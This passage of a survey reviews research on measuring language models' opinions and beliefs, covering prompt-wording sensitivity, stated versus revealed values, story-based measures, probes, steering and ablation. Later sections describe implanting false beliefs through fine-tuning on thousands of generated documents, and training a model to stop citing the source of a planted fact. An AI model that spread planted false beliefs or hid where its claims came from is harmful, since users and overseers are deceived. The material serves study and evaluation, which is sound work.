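The entropy is 0 when the model always chooses the same action, 1 when it chooses each half of the time, and about 0.72 when the split is 80 to 20. The entropy of the averaged answers is the sum of the average entropy within each wording and a measure of how far the wordings disagree. For the first model, the average entropy is 0 and the disagreement is 1. For the second, the average entropy is 1 and the disagreement is 0.

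In the clear-cut scenarios, the three smallest OpenAI models gave confident answers that changed with the wording and the order of the actions. The smallest models from Google and the research group BigScience were uncertain but consistent. Most of the other models chose the sensible action. In the ambiguous scenarios, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and a few others still had clear preferences, with splits of about 80 to 20 on average.

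The same separation would be useful for stories. If strangers are dangerous in half of a model's stories, the researcher should check whether each prompt produces a dangerous stranger about half the time, or whether some prompts nearly always do and others almost never do.

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found that very small changes in prompt wording could alter a model's apparent politics. They used the Political Compass Test, a popular online questionnaire with 62 statements such as "all authority should be questioned". Each statement has four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and the test converts the responses into an economic score and a social score. They introduced the statements in ten ways, for example by asking for the model's "view" instead of its "opinion", and set the temperature to zero so that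 random sampling played no part.

Both models tested this way, GPT-3.5 and a small Mistral model, always landed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart, but their positions within it varied widely. Each model's two most distant results were further apart than Joe Biden and Donald Trump were in the test website's 2020 placements. Depending on the wording, GPT-3.5 both agreed and disagreed with 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral did so with 14. These models could therefore be repeatably described as left of centre and libertarian, but not as further left than Biden.

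### Forced choices and open answers

The Political Compass Test can score an answer only if it picks one of four options. When Röttger and colleagues gave ten models these options without insisting on a choice, three of the four GPT models never picked one, and even the model that picked one most often failed to do so about a quarter of the time. In a sample of these unusable answers, 95 per cent included a statement that the model could not have an opinion, and many of those then gave arguments for both sides.

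Earlier researchers had mostly added an instruction to choose an answer, and some believed that this revealed a model's true views. Röttger and colleagues tried several such instructions, including a warning that the user would lose their job if the model didn't choose. GPT-3.5 mostly complied and GPT-4 almost never did. The Llama 2 models followed plain instructions but stopped complying when the prompt included a threat of bad consequences. An answer obtained this way is hard to defend as a model's real position, because the model would have taken no side without pressure.

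The researchers then asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral to write open-ended text about each statement, such as a blog post, but still required a clear stance. On 19 of the 62 statements, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed in the open-ended one. Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model switched from mostly disagreeing to mostly agreeing on any statement.

Röttger and colleagues report that the open answers were generally more right-wing on economics and more libertarian on social questions. But since every reversal was from agreement to disagreement, this may reflect the wording of the test's statements. A model that disagrees with everything will seem to move right if the answers that change are mostly responses to left-wing statements. The researchers coded 200 open answers by hand and found that 158 disagreed with the statement, which suggests that the format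 itself encouraged disagreement.

A standard remedy is to pair each statement with its opposite. Suppose a model agrees with "Strangers are usually honest" 80 per cent of the time and with "Strangers are usually dishonest" 60 per cent of the time. Counting disagreement with the second statement as support for the first gives two results for honesty, 80 and 40 per cent. Their average, 60 per cent, is a better estimate of the model's position, and the 20-point gap between the first result and the average reflects a tendency to agree with anything. In an earlier study that Röttger and colleagues reviewed, GPT-3.5 seemed considerably more centrist when the researchers negated the statements.

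More recent work shows that the problem is not limited to the Political Compass Test. In *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) asked models from several companies 206 questions from the World Values Survey. They determined each answer in three ways: from the probability of the option's letter, from the probability of the whole answer, and from text that the model generated. With all three methods, answers changed when the researchers altered the style of the prompt, reversed the order of the option labels or replaced letters with numbers. The probability of the whole answer was usually the most stable measure, and larger models were more stable than smaller ones. Generated text was not consistently more stable than the probability of a single letter, so reading what a model writes does not by itself solve the problem.

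### Writing about an issue in a thousand ways

The best response so far to the problem of wording is to use many real prompts. For *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) extracted 3,916 templates for writing requests, including essays, stories and raps, from conversations between users and chatbots. They combined these templates with 212 issues. In their experiments they used 1,000 of the templates and generated five texts from each prompt with eight models, all available by November 2024. A Llama model then classified every text on a five-point scale from entirely positive to entirely negative about the issue, with a separate category for refusals.

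With 1,000 templates, the standard error of the share of texts in a category is at most √(0.25/1000), or 1.6 percentage points, even if the stance depends entirely on the template. For every model, at least half of the texts fell into the same category on over 70 per cent of the issues. For GPT-4o mini, this was true of 180 of the 212 issues, with 111 leaning positive or negative and 69 neutral. The models' stances were also very similar, with a few exceptions such as China's political system, where Alibaba's Qwen was more positive than the others.

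This finding is compatible with the unstable results of 2024, because a model can have a clear majority position across a thousand prompts and still take the opposite position in response to several hundred of them. A user who makes only one request may therefore get an answer that differs from the majority position a researcher finds by averaging all the responses.

The results may also depend on how the issues were worded, because the main comparison used only one neutral phrase for each. The issues on which GPT-4o mini was most consistently neutral included "the ethics of abortion" and "the societal impact of AI", which sound like titles for a balanced essay. Those on which it was most positive included "helping the homeless" and "the reduction of carbon emissions", which sound like goals. Wording can't explain everything, since the models leaned clearly against the death penalty even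 when the issue was phrased as the ethics of the death penalty. But using a thousand templates doesn't test the effect of the phrase placed in them. Trying a few alternatives, such as "the legalisation of abortion" or "the costs of cutting emissions", would show how much it matters.

Röttger and colleagues also tested how easily a prompt could change these positions. When the prompt asked for a text about an issue "being bad", GPT-4o mini produced mostly negative texts on 197 of the 212 issues, although it did so least often on issues it normally wrote about favourably. These positions are therefore defaults that a user can usually override by adding two words, but they still matter because many users won't do so.

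### Combining four measures of political preference

Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, compared formats by applying four measures to the same models, including 20 conversational models and six base models:

| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary | whether generated text uses more phrases typical of Democrats or of Republicans in the US Congress |
| Policy recommendations | whether a coder judges them left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning |
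| Sentiment | whether text about 290 public figures is kinder to those on the left or the right |
| Questionnaires | the average position on three political tests, each taken ten times |

All four methods put the conversational models left of centre on average. Their agreement is useful evidence because the methods have different weaknesses. For instance, a questionnaire may have slanted questions, but that can't explain why a model writes more favourably about left-wing politicians.

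The measures are not fully independent, though. GPT-4o mini coded the texts for two of them, so if it treats ordinary praise of public services as left-wing, for example, this could affect both. The vocabulary count uses the same texts as those two measures but needs no coder. Rozado also validated it on a million news articles, where it correlated at 0.80 with independent ratings of how far left or right each outlet was.

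Rozado ranked the models by their mean score on the four measures, each standardised so that a score of 1 means one standard deviation above the average model. Averaging reduces random error but can hide disagreement between the measures. A model that scores 1, 1, −1 and −1 gets the same mean as one that scores zero on all four, although only the first has strongly conflicting results. The correlations between the four measures across models would be more informative than the combined ranking, because the measures can all place most models on the left and still rank them differently.

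The questionnaires placed the base models near the centre, but the three measures of generated text placed them slightly to the left. Rozado suggests that base models often answer the questions incoherently. Random answers to a balanced questionnaire average out near the centre, so a centrist score can mean either that a model consistently takes moderate positions or that its answers are noise. Repeating the test would distinguish the two, since a moderate model would answer each question similarly every time.

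*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) justifies relying on the Political Compass Test with earlier evidence that different tests agree in direction. However, it presents its results as positions on that test, not as evidence of how models reason about politics without constraints. Röttger and colleagues recommended this kind of limited claim in 2024.

### Stated values and indirect measures

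If a reading describes a model's opinion or value, it should help predict what the model does when nobody asks about it. Shen and colleagues tested this by turning survey questions into small dilemmas. For the question about the importance of family, one dilemma involved a spouse who wants to bring elderly parents into the home. The models rated two responses, preparing a room and finding a care facility nearby. In most cases, the correlation between the ratings and the values from the survey questions was only 0.1 to 0.3.

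A low correlation can mean that two measurements capture different things, but it can also mean that one or both are unreliable. The standard formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two measurements, each defined as its correlation with a repetition of itself. If both are 0.5, a true correlation of 0.6 will look like 0.3. Shen and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging over different prompts and option orders, but without the two reliabilities it is impossible to say how much of the weakness remains. The dilemmas also came from GPT-4 Turbo, and some of them may not depend much on the value in question. Someone who cares deeply about family could easily choose the care facility.

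Arunasalam and colleagues used tasks that are closer to real behaviour, because they never mention values. One task was to buy a fruit basket from either a farmers' market for $50 or a chain store for $45. Among 100 Americans, 76 per cent chose the market. Claude always chose it, and each of the other five models chose it at most 5 per cent of the time. All six models always paid extra for a retailer that does not sell its customers' data, compared with 70 per cent of the people.

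These look like strong preferences, but changing the order of the options substantially changed the models' choices. Paraphrasing the prompts usually made little difference, so a researcher who tested only paraphrases would have thought the results much more reliable than they were. Tasks without a list of options avoid this problem, but two tasks meant to show the same kind of value can still give different impressions. In two tasks meant to reveal financial priorities, Gemini tipped almost as generously as people did but hardly ever paid extra at the market, so neither "generous" nor "thrifty" would describe it in both. The study compares models with people, not with the models' own stated values, so it can't show whether a model acts against what it claims to value.

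*Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models Still Form Biased Associations* (Bai and colleagues, 2025) examined eight models that appeared unbiased on standard tests. In one task, a model had to attach one of two names or groups to each word in a list, for example a man's or a woman's name to words about home and work. In another, it had to compare two people and make a decision about them. The researchers found widespread stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health.

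The indirect test and the direct questions measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that the indirect test uncovers what the models really think or that their egalitarian answers are a cover. A direct question is about whether a stereotype is true or fair, while the word task is about which words go together and provides no way to answer that neither name fits better. As with free associations, a stereotypical answer may show only that the model has learned a familiar pattern. The decisions are stronger evidence of a problem, since a biased decision can harm someone regardless of how the model answers questions about equality.

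*Assessing Language Models' Worldview for Fiction Generation* (Khatun and Brown, 2024) compared stories, another indirect measure, with direct answers. The researchers asked nine models in five different ways whether each of 885 statements, including facts, conspiracy theories and stereotypes, was true. In one version the user claimed to believe the statement, and in another to disbelieve it. GPT-3 often agreed with both, telling one user that affirmative action is necessary and another that it is not. The researchers judged only GPT-4 Turbo and Zephyr, a much smaller open model, to be reasonably consistent.

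Khatun and Brown then asked four models, those two and two less consistent ones, for stories based on 20 of the statements. The stories were strikingly similar. In a typical story about unicorns, everyone believes that unicorns do not exist until somebody finds one in the jungle. None of the stories took place in a world where unicorns had always been ordinary animals. The researchers interpret this similarity as a sign that the models lack a stable view of the world that they could alter for fiction.

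The stories are weak evidence for that conclusion. The models were prompted to make the statement true, so a story in which unicorns exist doesn't show whether the model would call them real. The plot is even compatible with a fairly stable view of the world, since it starts from the real state of affairs and the unicorn comes as a surprise. The consistent models also wrote much the same stories as the inconsistent ones, so consistency in direct answers did not predict much about the fiction. A better comparison would leave the truth of the statement open, for instance by asking for a story in which a child wants to know whether unicorns exist.

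In *Style over Story*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2025) had models choose features for a story without writing it. Six models, including GPT-5, picked from a list of 200 requirements about style, events, characters and setting. In the main version, where they picked 20, they chose requirements about style 78 per cent more often than those about events. The preference for style remained when the prompt emphasised quality or creativity, although emphasising creativity led the models to choose more requirements about setting and fewer about events. The result is repeatable, but it concerns choosing from a list, and the paper limits its claims to that. A model that picks mostly stylistic requirements could still write eventful stories, and the paper cites evidence both for and against a match between stated preferences and behaviour.

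### One distorted format, or no single opinion

When two formats disagree, one of them may be distorting an opinion that the other measures correctly. Alternatively, the model may have no single opinion, only tendencies that differ from one setting to another. These explanations predict different patterns across topics. In this invented example, the figures are the shares of responses that treat something as dangerous:

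| | Strangers | Dogs | Big cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice answers | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Stories, pattern A | 50% | 70% | 40% |
| Stories, pattern B | 60% | 20% | 50% |

In pattern A, the stories score 20 points higher on every topic, probably because plots need threats. Subtracting 20 from the story scores makes the two formats agree, which suggests that both measure the same thing but at least one distorts it. A third measurement can show which one. If the model's advice to users treats strangers as dangerous in about 30 per cent of cases, dogs in about 50 and cities in about 20, the stories overstate the danger.

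In pattern B, no simple correction makes the two formats agree. The disagreement could still be noise, so the researcher should first repeat both measurements with new prompts. If both results recur, the model has one stable tendency in questionnaires and another in fiction. The evidence for separate tendencies would be stronger if each format also predicted the model's behaviour in similar settings, with questionnaire answers matching the advice it gives and stories matching what it writes in a role-playing game. Asking which format shows the model's real opinion of dogs would then be pointless.

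The existing evidence suggests both that the format can distort a model's answers and that models sometimes have no settled position. The reversals that Röttger and colleagues found in 2024 all went from agreement to disagreement, as we would expect if the format distorted the answers. But even within the open-ended format, changes of wording reversed the answer at least once on 13 of the 62 statements for GPT-3.5 and 10 for Mistral. The models may have had no settled position on those statements, though they took the same side every time on others. Röttger and colleagues therefore place the models somewhere between a single stable persona and a wide range of possible characters, and expect more thorough post-training to make later models more stable.

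For factual questions, Smolin and Wilder's experiment is better evidence of something single and stable, because one hidden number predicted most of the capable models' answers to other prompts about the same case. None of the studies described here ran that test on contested opinions with stories included. A researcher could estimate a hidden number for each of several hundred topics from a model's direct answers, then use those numbers to predict how the model's stories treat the topics. If one number per topic predicts the stories nearly as well as one batch of stories predicts another, the model has a single opinion on each topic, and any remaining gap between the formats is distortion. If adding a second number for fiction clearly improves predictions for new batches of stories, the model has at least two tendencies, and a reading from its stories applies only to its stories.

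## Testing readings against the model's internal representations

The hidden number that Smolin and Wilder inferred for each case predicts a capable model's answers, but their experiment doesn't show that any such number exists inside the model. The same is true of a concept map or a count of dangerous wolves. To find out how a model produces its stories, researchers have to examine its internal activity and, if possible, alter it.

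### How different models can tell the same stories

Two models can both make the wolf dangerous in 80 per cent of their stories (log-odds of 1.39) for different reasons. Suppose the word "wolf" activates a general representation of danger in the first model and a representation of fairy tales in the second, and that each representation raises the log-odds of a dangerous wolf by 2. If researchers blocked the danger representation in both models, the log-odds in the first would fall to −0.61, making the wolf dangerous in 35 per cent of its stories, while the second would stay at 80 per cent.

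More output would narrow down the possibilities, since the first model should also give campers more alarming advice. But a third model could have learned to write alarming stories and to give alarming advice separately. If its responses always matched the first model's, we couldn't tell the two apart by prompting them further.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give another reason to examine a model's internal representations. Economists can pay people for accurate forecasts to encourage honest reports, but a model can't receive the money and may not care about it. But researchers can read every number in a model, change any of them and rerun it from the same state, which nobody can do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that behaviour alone would reveal stable beliefs, which now looks too pessimistic for factual questions, given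 Smolin and Wilder's results.

### Probes, features and interventions

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, which it revises in a series of layers. The numbers at a given layer are the model's *activations*. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 4,096 of them per token at each layer.

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that takes activations as its input. To build a truth probe like the one that Sturgeon and colleagues used on Darwin's beliefs, researchers collect activations h for many statements that they know to be true or false, then fit weights w and a constant b so that

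Pr(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

comes out high for the true statements and low for the false ones. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far a new statement lies along it.

A probe can pick up the wrong property. Herrmann and Levinstein tested an earlier team's truth probes, which had been over 80 per cent accurate on a set of common facts. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent, even after the probes had some training on other negated sentences. The probes had found something that coincided with truth only in the original sentences. Even a probe that does track truth shows only that the information is present in the model, not that the model uses it.

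A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of *features*, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. One feature might stand for physical spaces and another for personal relationships.

The other tools change the model's activity while it runs. *Ablation* removes the contribution of a component, such as a feature. *Steering* adds a vector v to the activations, with a multiplier α that sets its strength:

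h′ = h + αv

A common choice for v is the average activation for happy texts minus the average for other texts. *Patching* copies activations from one run of the model into another. If copying the activations for "wolf" into a story about a sheep makes the model describe the sheep as dangerous, those activations carried the information that the animal is dangerous.

### What a belief representation would need

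Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for calling an internal representation belief-like. Each is a matter of degree. The last column of the table applies them to the reading that a model believes wolves are dangerous:

| Criterion | Requirement | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Beliefs decoded from the representation are mostly true where the model should know the answer | The method gives correct results for settled facts about animals |
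| Coherence | Reworded and logically related statements get compatible values | "Wolves are dangerous" and "Wolves are harmless" don't both come out as true |
| Uniformity | One decoding method works across subjects | A probe trained on cities and numbers also works on wolves |
| Use | The model uses the representation to produce its output | Weakening the representation makes camping advice less cautious |

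A count of dangerous wolves in a model's stories can only suggest what to look for inside the model. It can't meet any of these criteria by itself, because they apply to the model's internal representations.

Accuracy is hard to apply to opinions because, as Herrmann and Levinstein explain, a test set needs settled answers, which excludes claims such as "humans have free will". A researcher would have to validate a probe on facts and then trust it on contested questions, which requires a high degree of uniformity in how the model represents the two. Earlier work that they describe gives some evidence against that uniformity, since the direction that separated true from false statements about cities could differ between positive and negative sentences.

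A probe's outputs could be coherent even if it tracks what is true in a story rather than in the real world. Herrmann and Levinstein note that many properties other than truth are coherent, including being true in some other possible world. A fairy tale describes such a world; in "Little Red Riding Hood", for example, a wolf can talk. Researchers could check what a probe tracks by comparing its outputs for the same statement with and without the story in front of it.

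It is also hard to predict how a model would use a belief when writing fiction. Herrmann and Levinstein note that true beliefs help both honest and deceptive systems, although the two produce very different output. Similarly, a model that represents wolves as harmless might draw on that in a story where the villagers fear the wrong animal. It is easier to predict how the belief would affect advice to campers, so such advice is a better test of whether the model uses it.

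### Following a story through a model's activations

Few studies compare a map made from a model's responses with one made from its activations. Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for emotions in *Stories in Space*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B short synthetic stories and, after each sentence, asked it to rate the story from 0 to 10 on each of six emotions: happiness, sadness, anger, surprise, fear and disgust. Each score was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, then divided by 10. A model that gave equal probability to 6 and 8 would therefore score 0.7.

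In one story, the happiness rating drops when the hero falls into a hole, and the sadness rating rises when he finds a group of frightened creatures further down. Both changes reverse when he rescues them. The researchers call such a sequence of ratings a *belief trajectory*.

They then ran the same partial stories without the questions and recorded the activations at the last token. Linear probes trained on these activations predicted the emotion ratings for held-out stories with a typical error of 0.09 on the 0-to-1 scale. The activations therefore contained information about the emotions even when the model wasn't asked about them.

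To compare the ratings with the activations, Bigelow and colleagues reduced each to a low-dimensional map and found the centre of the strongest examples of each emotion. The distances between these centres on the ratings map correlated with those on the activation map at 0.92. For six genres, the correlation was 0.89.

A third set of six concepts, chosen to have no clear structure, still had a correlation of 0.71. Part of the agreement may come from the stories themselves. If stories with a lot of fear also tend to be sad, any two measurements of those stories will probably place fear near sadness. A map made only from the words in the stories would be a useful comparison.

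Six concepts also form only 15 pairs, and a correlation of 0.71 across 15 pairs has a p-value of about 0.003, but the paper reports one below 0.001. The published p-values fit 36 comparisons better, which suggests that the researchers counted every pair twice and included each concept's distance from itself. Those distances are zero on both maps by definition, so including them would raise the correlation.

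The steering results are more informative, because they test a prediction. Steering the model towards sadness also raised its ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. Steering for one emotion generally had more effect on emotions that were closer to it on the ratings map. The strength of this correlation was 0.65 for emotions and 0.42 for genres, though these figures may include the effect of steering each concept on itself, which is naturally large. A map made from the model's responses therefore partly predicted the effects of changing its activations.

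However, the ratings are beliefs about the story, not about the world. A model that rates a story as sad has understood it but doesn't have to hold any gloomy opinion itself. Bigelow and colleagues also studied how the model interprets stories rather than what it writes in its own, so their method supports readings from direct ratings better than readings from generated fiction.

### Removing the features for agency and events

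In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) altered the model while it generated text. They wanted to find the components that make a text more or less like a story, a quality they call narrativity. They scored narrativity from 1 to 5 on three dimensions: *agency* (how prominent the characters are and how they experience events), *event sequencing* (the clear ordering of events), and *world building* (the creation of a setting readers can imagine).

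The researchers ran 13,530 short texts through three base models and looked for sparse autoencoder features whose activity rose with narrativity. In Llama 3.1 8B they found 1,211, about 0.1 per cent of the total. They then removed these features and measured how much worse the model became at predicting 394 other texts that people had rated for narrativity. Its predictions worsened more on texts with higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.84. When they removed the same number of random features instead, the correlation was 0.04.

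Next, they divided the features according to which dimension each one tracked most closely, and removed one group at a time while the model answered requests such as "Write a story about a teacher." Two other language models scored the results. The table shows approximate scores for Llama, calculated by subtracting the reported drops from its average scores without ablation:

| Request and features removed | Agency | Event sequencing | World building |
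|---|---|---|---|
| Story, none | 4.05 | 3.27 | 3.28 |
| Story, agency features | 1.67 | 1.25 | 1.71 |
| Story, event features | 3.06 | 1.68 | 2.37 |
| Story, world features | 3.60 | 2.63 | 2.84 |
| Explanation, none | 1.78 | 1.49 | 1.96 |

In Llama, removing the agency features reduced event sequencing by 2.02 points, more than the 1.59 points from removing the event features. The pattern was the same in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Gemma's agency group was almost twice as large as its event group, which might explain its greater effect, but Llama's groups were nearly equal in size, with 416 and 414 features.

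Liu and colleagues tentatively conclude that the models' implicit theory of narrative centres on agents. The last row of the table suggests a simpler account, that the model may have stopped writing stories altogether. Without the agency features, the scores for stories fall slightly below those for explanations on all three dimensions. In one of the paper's examples, the unaltered Llama was asked for a story about repairing a bicycle and described someone who swerves to avoid a car and falls off. Without the agency features, it wrote that repairing a bicycle "is a task that requires patience" and began to list the steps. An explanation like this has few events to put in order, whether or not the features for events were affected. Scoring only the outputs that were still stories would help separate the two accounts.

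The labels on features are also unreliable. An automatic method generated them, and many describe punctuation rather than narrative. In Gemma, features with almost identical labels about the ends of sentences fell into all three groups. Liu and colleagues acknowledge criticism that sparse autoencoders may not find a unique set of features, so another autoencoder might divide the same model into different features.

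The experiment shows that researchers can find internal features that matter for the form of a story and confirm this by removing them. It also shows that a feature's label is not enough to establish what the model believes. If a researcher removed a feature labeled "danger" and the model then wrote about fewer dangerous wolves, the researcher might conclude that the model associates wolves with danger. That conclusion would be unjustified if the removal had only stopped the model from writing text in which anyone is in danger.

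### Transplanting a character into another prompt

Pan and colleagues added a form of patching to their search for biased associations. They first ran their basic prompt about two characters through the smaller Llama model and recorded the layer 2 activations for the words that varied, such as a character's name and religion. They then gave the model a new prompt, which asked for a story about "X X X X X X", and replaced the activations of the Xs at layer 3 with the recorded ones. They coded the resulting stories and ran the statistics as before.

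They expected this to reveal biases that ordinary prompts might hide. These are some of the totals:

| Group | Associations, ordinary prompt | Associations, transplanted activations |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 277 | 332 |
| Men | 167 | 266 |
| Buddhist | 755 | 369 |
| Christian | 722 | 225 |
| Jewish | 678 | 244 |
| Muslim | 832 | 318 |

The totals for all four racial groups rose slightly. Pan and colleagues suggest that religion produced more associations with the ordinary prompt because explicit cues in the text easily activate religious concepts. They may be right, but the transplant may also have failed to convey the character's religion reliably. If many of the stories about Christians never mentioned Christianity, the number of associations would fall for a reason unrelated to bias. The researchers could have measured how often the stories mentioned the character's religion.

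The new prompt also differed from the original in both its wording and the transplanted activations. Writing the characters and the place into the new prompt in ordinary words would show how much of the fall comes from the prompt. The choice of layer also matters, because a model has done little processing by layer 2, so the activations for "Christian" may carry little more than the word itself. After the transplant, "devout" dominated the leading associations for Christians, as it might if the model had received the word and little else.

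Pan and colleagues transplanted activations but still read the associations from generated stories, so the results depend on the same coder, score and significance test as their other counts. They do not measure how the model organises these associations internally. To measure that, Pan and colleagues could have tested how close the activations for "Christian" and "devout" are, or whether a probe for devoutness responds to a Christian character before the story describes that character.

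### Implanted beliefs

None of these experiments can show whether a reading is right, because nobody knows what Llama believes about strangers or wolves. One solution is to give a model a belief and check whether the reading matches it.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deeply a model can hold such a belief. They used 24 false facts, ranging from invented news events to claims that contradict basic science. One of the facts was that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They compared three ways of implanting each fact in Llama 3.3 70B:

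- a system prompt, chosen as the most convincing of 20;
- direct edits to the model's weights, using an existing technique;
- fine-tuning on 40,000 generated documents that treat the fact as true, such as news articles and textbook passages, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

The researchers measured the depth of belief by its generality, robustness and internal representation. To test generality, they gave the models tasks in which the fact mattered indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The prompted and fine-tuned models used most of the false facts in these tasks, while the edited models mostly did not.

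The researchers tested whether the beliefs withstood challenge. In one test, they told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from first principles. In another, a second model argued against the belief over four turns. Beliefs instilled by prompting often collapsed, but most of those instilled by fine-tuning survived, apart from some of the most absurd. One fine-tuned model used a false law of gravity in physics problems but identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A reader who saw only its answers to the physics problems would have concluded that it firmly believed the law.

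A truth probe trained on general knowledge classified most implanted claims as true, and the original facts as false, in both the prompted and the fine-tuned models. But Sturgeon and colleagues found that prompting a model to play Darwin hardly changed their truth probe's results. The prompts may explain the difference, since Slocum and colleagues' prompts argued for the false fact, while the Darwin prompt only assigned a role. Either way, a single probe result does not reliably show how firmly a model holds a belief.

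The researchers therefore tried a stricter test on a smaller model. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts they had not implanted, for 60 subjects in total. They trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of the subjects, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each subject. The probe detected most of the false facts as false, but it failed on all the implanted events from after the model's training data ended and on three of the five false events from before then. It found no direction that separated these plausible claims from real knowledge.

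Even a successful probe does not prove disbelief. Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probe relied on words for surprise, which were more common in the generated documents than in ordinary web pages. The study also covers only isolated facts, so it doesn't show whether the method can implant an opinion or a whole outlook.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to avoid training a new model for every fact. They fine-tuned one model on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by a tag stating its fact. They then put a new fact in the tag and asked the model about it. They counted an answer as belief only if the model acted on the fact without citing the prompt as its source. For Qwen3-8B, the rate of belief on simple questions rose from 9 per cent before training to 65 per cent after training on 100 facts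 and 86 per cent after 10,000. Beliefs set through the tag were abandoned more often under challenge than beliefs implanted one at a time.

The researchers also trained the model not to mention the tag, and rewarded it for complying. They point out that this makes the measurement harder to trust, because a model could learn to stop citing the prompt without believing the fact any more than before. They wanted evidence that did not depend on what the model wrote.

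Sutradhar and Roger used the *Jacobian lens*, a tool from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). The lens estimates how a change in the activations at a given layer would affect the model's final state, then translates the result into words. *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (MindBlog, 2026) describes these as concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize", whether or not it does. Sutradhar and Roger measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared in the middle layers while the model answered.

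These words appeared in the original model well above their usual level when the prompt contained a false fact. In a model fine-tuned on a single false fact, they appeared for other false facts but not for that one. In the model trained with tags, new false facts looked like true ones by this measure. When a model would not have accepted the fact in its own answer, the researchers had it process an answer from the tag-trained model that did, so that differences in wording would not explain the result.

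Researchers could test a reading from stories by giving a model the opening "A wolf came to the village" and using the lens to check whether "danger" comes up in the middle layers before any threat appears in the text. But a model can be ready to mention danger without believing in it, especially in a fairy tale. The lens may also miss some associations. According to MindBlog's summary, Gurnee and colleagues argue that only a privileged set of representations is available for report, while most of the model's processing is automatic. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) places this set within a band of intermediate layers. An association that shapes stories through the automatic processing might never appear in the lens.

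### A proposal for testing a concept map

None of these studies put a map or reading from generated text through all the checks it needs. The following proposed design combines methods that researchers have used separately and applies them to a concept map of, say, 30 animals and qualities, such as "wolf", "fox", "danger" and "loyalty". It requires access to the model's internals.

1. **Make the concept map.** Prompt the model for related concepts many times and turn the frequency of each link into a distance. Distances on the finished drawing won't do, because they depend on the layout program.
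2. **Measure internal distances.** Put each concept into a set of neutral sentences, average its activations and calculate how far apart the averages are. Choose the layer with a separate set of concepts, so that the result doesn't benefit from a lucky choice.
3. **Make a map from word co-occurrence alone.** Count how often each pair of concepts appears in the same passage of ordinary text, compared with how often it would by chance.
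4. **Compare the three maps.** Find out whether the concept map matches the internal distances better than its resemblance to the word counts would explain.
5. **Intervene on one concept.** Write down the expected changes first, then alter the activations and make the map again.
6. **Look for an implanted belief.** Repeat the reading on models with and without a belief that the researcher has implanted.

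The comparison with word counts is necessary because both the model's replies and its activations come from training on text in which "wolf" and "danger" often appear together. If the concept map and the internal distances have a correlation of r_MI, and their correlations with the word counts are r_MC and r_IC, the correlation that remains after allowing for the word counts is

r = (r_MI − r_MC × r_IC) / √((1 − r_MC²)(1 − r_IC²))

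Suppose the concept map and the internal distances have a correlation of 0.7. If each has a correlation of 0.5 with the word counts, the correlation between them after controlling for word counts is 0.6, and the map captures something the word counts miss. If each has a correlation of 0.8 with the word counts, the remaining correlation is only about 0.17. The map might still be accurate, but the researcher could have made nearly the same map without using the model.

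The 435 pairs formed by thirty concepts are not independent observations, because one misplaced concept affects 29 distances. To test whether a correlation could be due to chance, the researcher can shuffle the names of the concepts on one map thousands of times and count how often the shuffled map matches the other map as well as the original did.

The intervention tests whether the model uses the relations shown in the map. The researcher could weaken the part of the "wolf" activations that points towards "danger". If the model represents coyotes as close to wolves and sheepdogs as far away, as the map shows, stories about coyotes might then contain somewhat less danger, while stories about sheepdogs should hardly change. The researcher can also predict these side effects from the word-count map and check which map gives better predictions. A random change of the same size serves as a control,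 because any large disturbance could make stories less dramatic.

The coding should also cover signs of danger other than the word "danger". Steering can make a model avoid the word while the villagers in its stories still bolt their doors at night. If the villagers leave their doors open and the model's camping advice also becomes less cautious, the representation affects more than word choice, which is closer to what Herrmann and Levinstein mean by use.

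For the last step, the researcher could teach 20 copies of the model that a harmless river fish is venomous, using a different set of documents for each copy. The researcher would then use Slocum and colleagues' tests to confirm that each copy had acquired the belief, since otherwise a reading that didn't find it might be correct. Another 20 copies would learn from similar documents that describe the fish accurately. These are a better comparison than the original model because fine-tuning itself has side effects. Sutradhar and Roger found, for example, that models fine-tuned on a single false fact became worse at telling real things from invented ones. Coders would then read stories about the fish from all 40 copies, without knowing which documents each copy was trained on, and judge whether each copy believes the fish is venomous.

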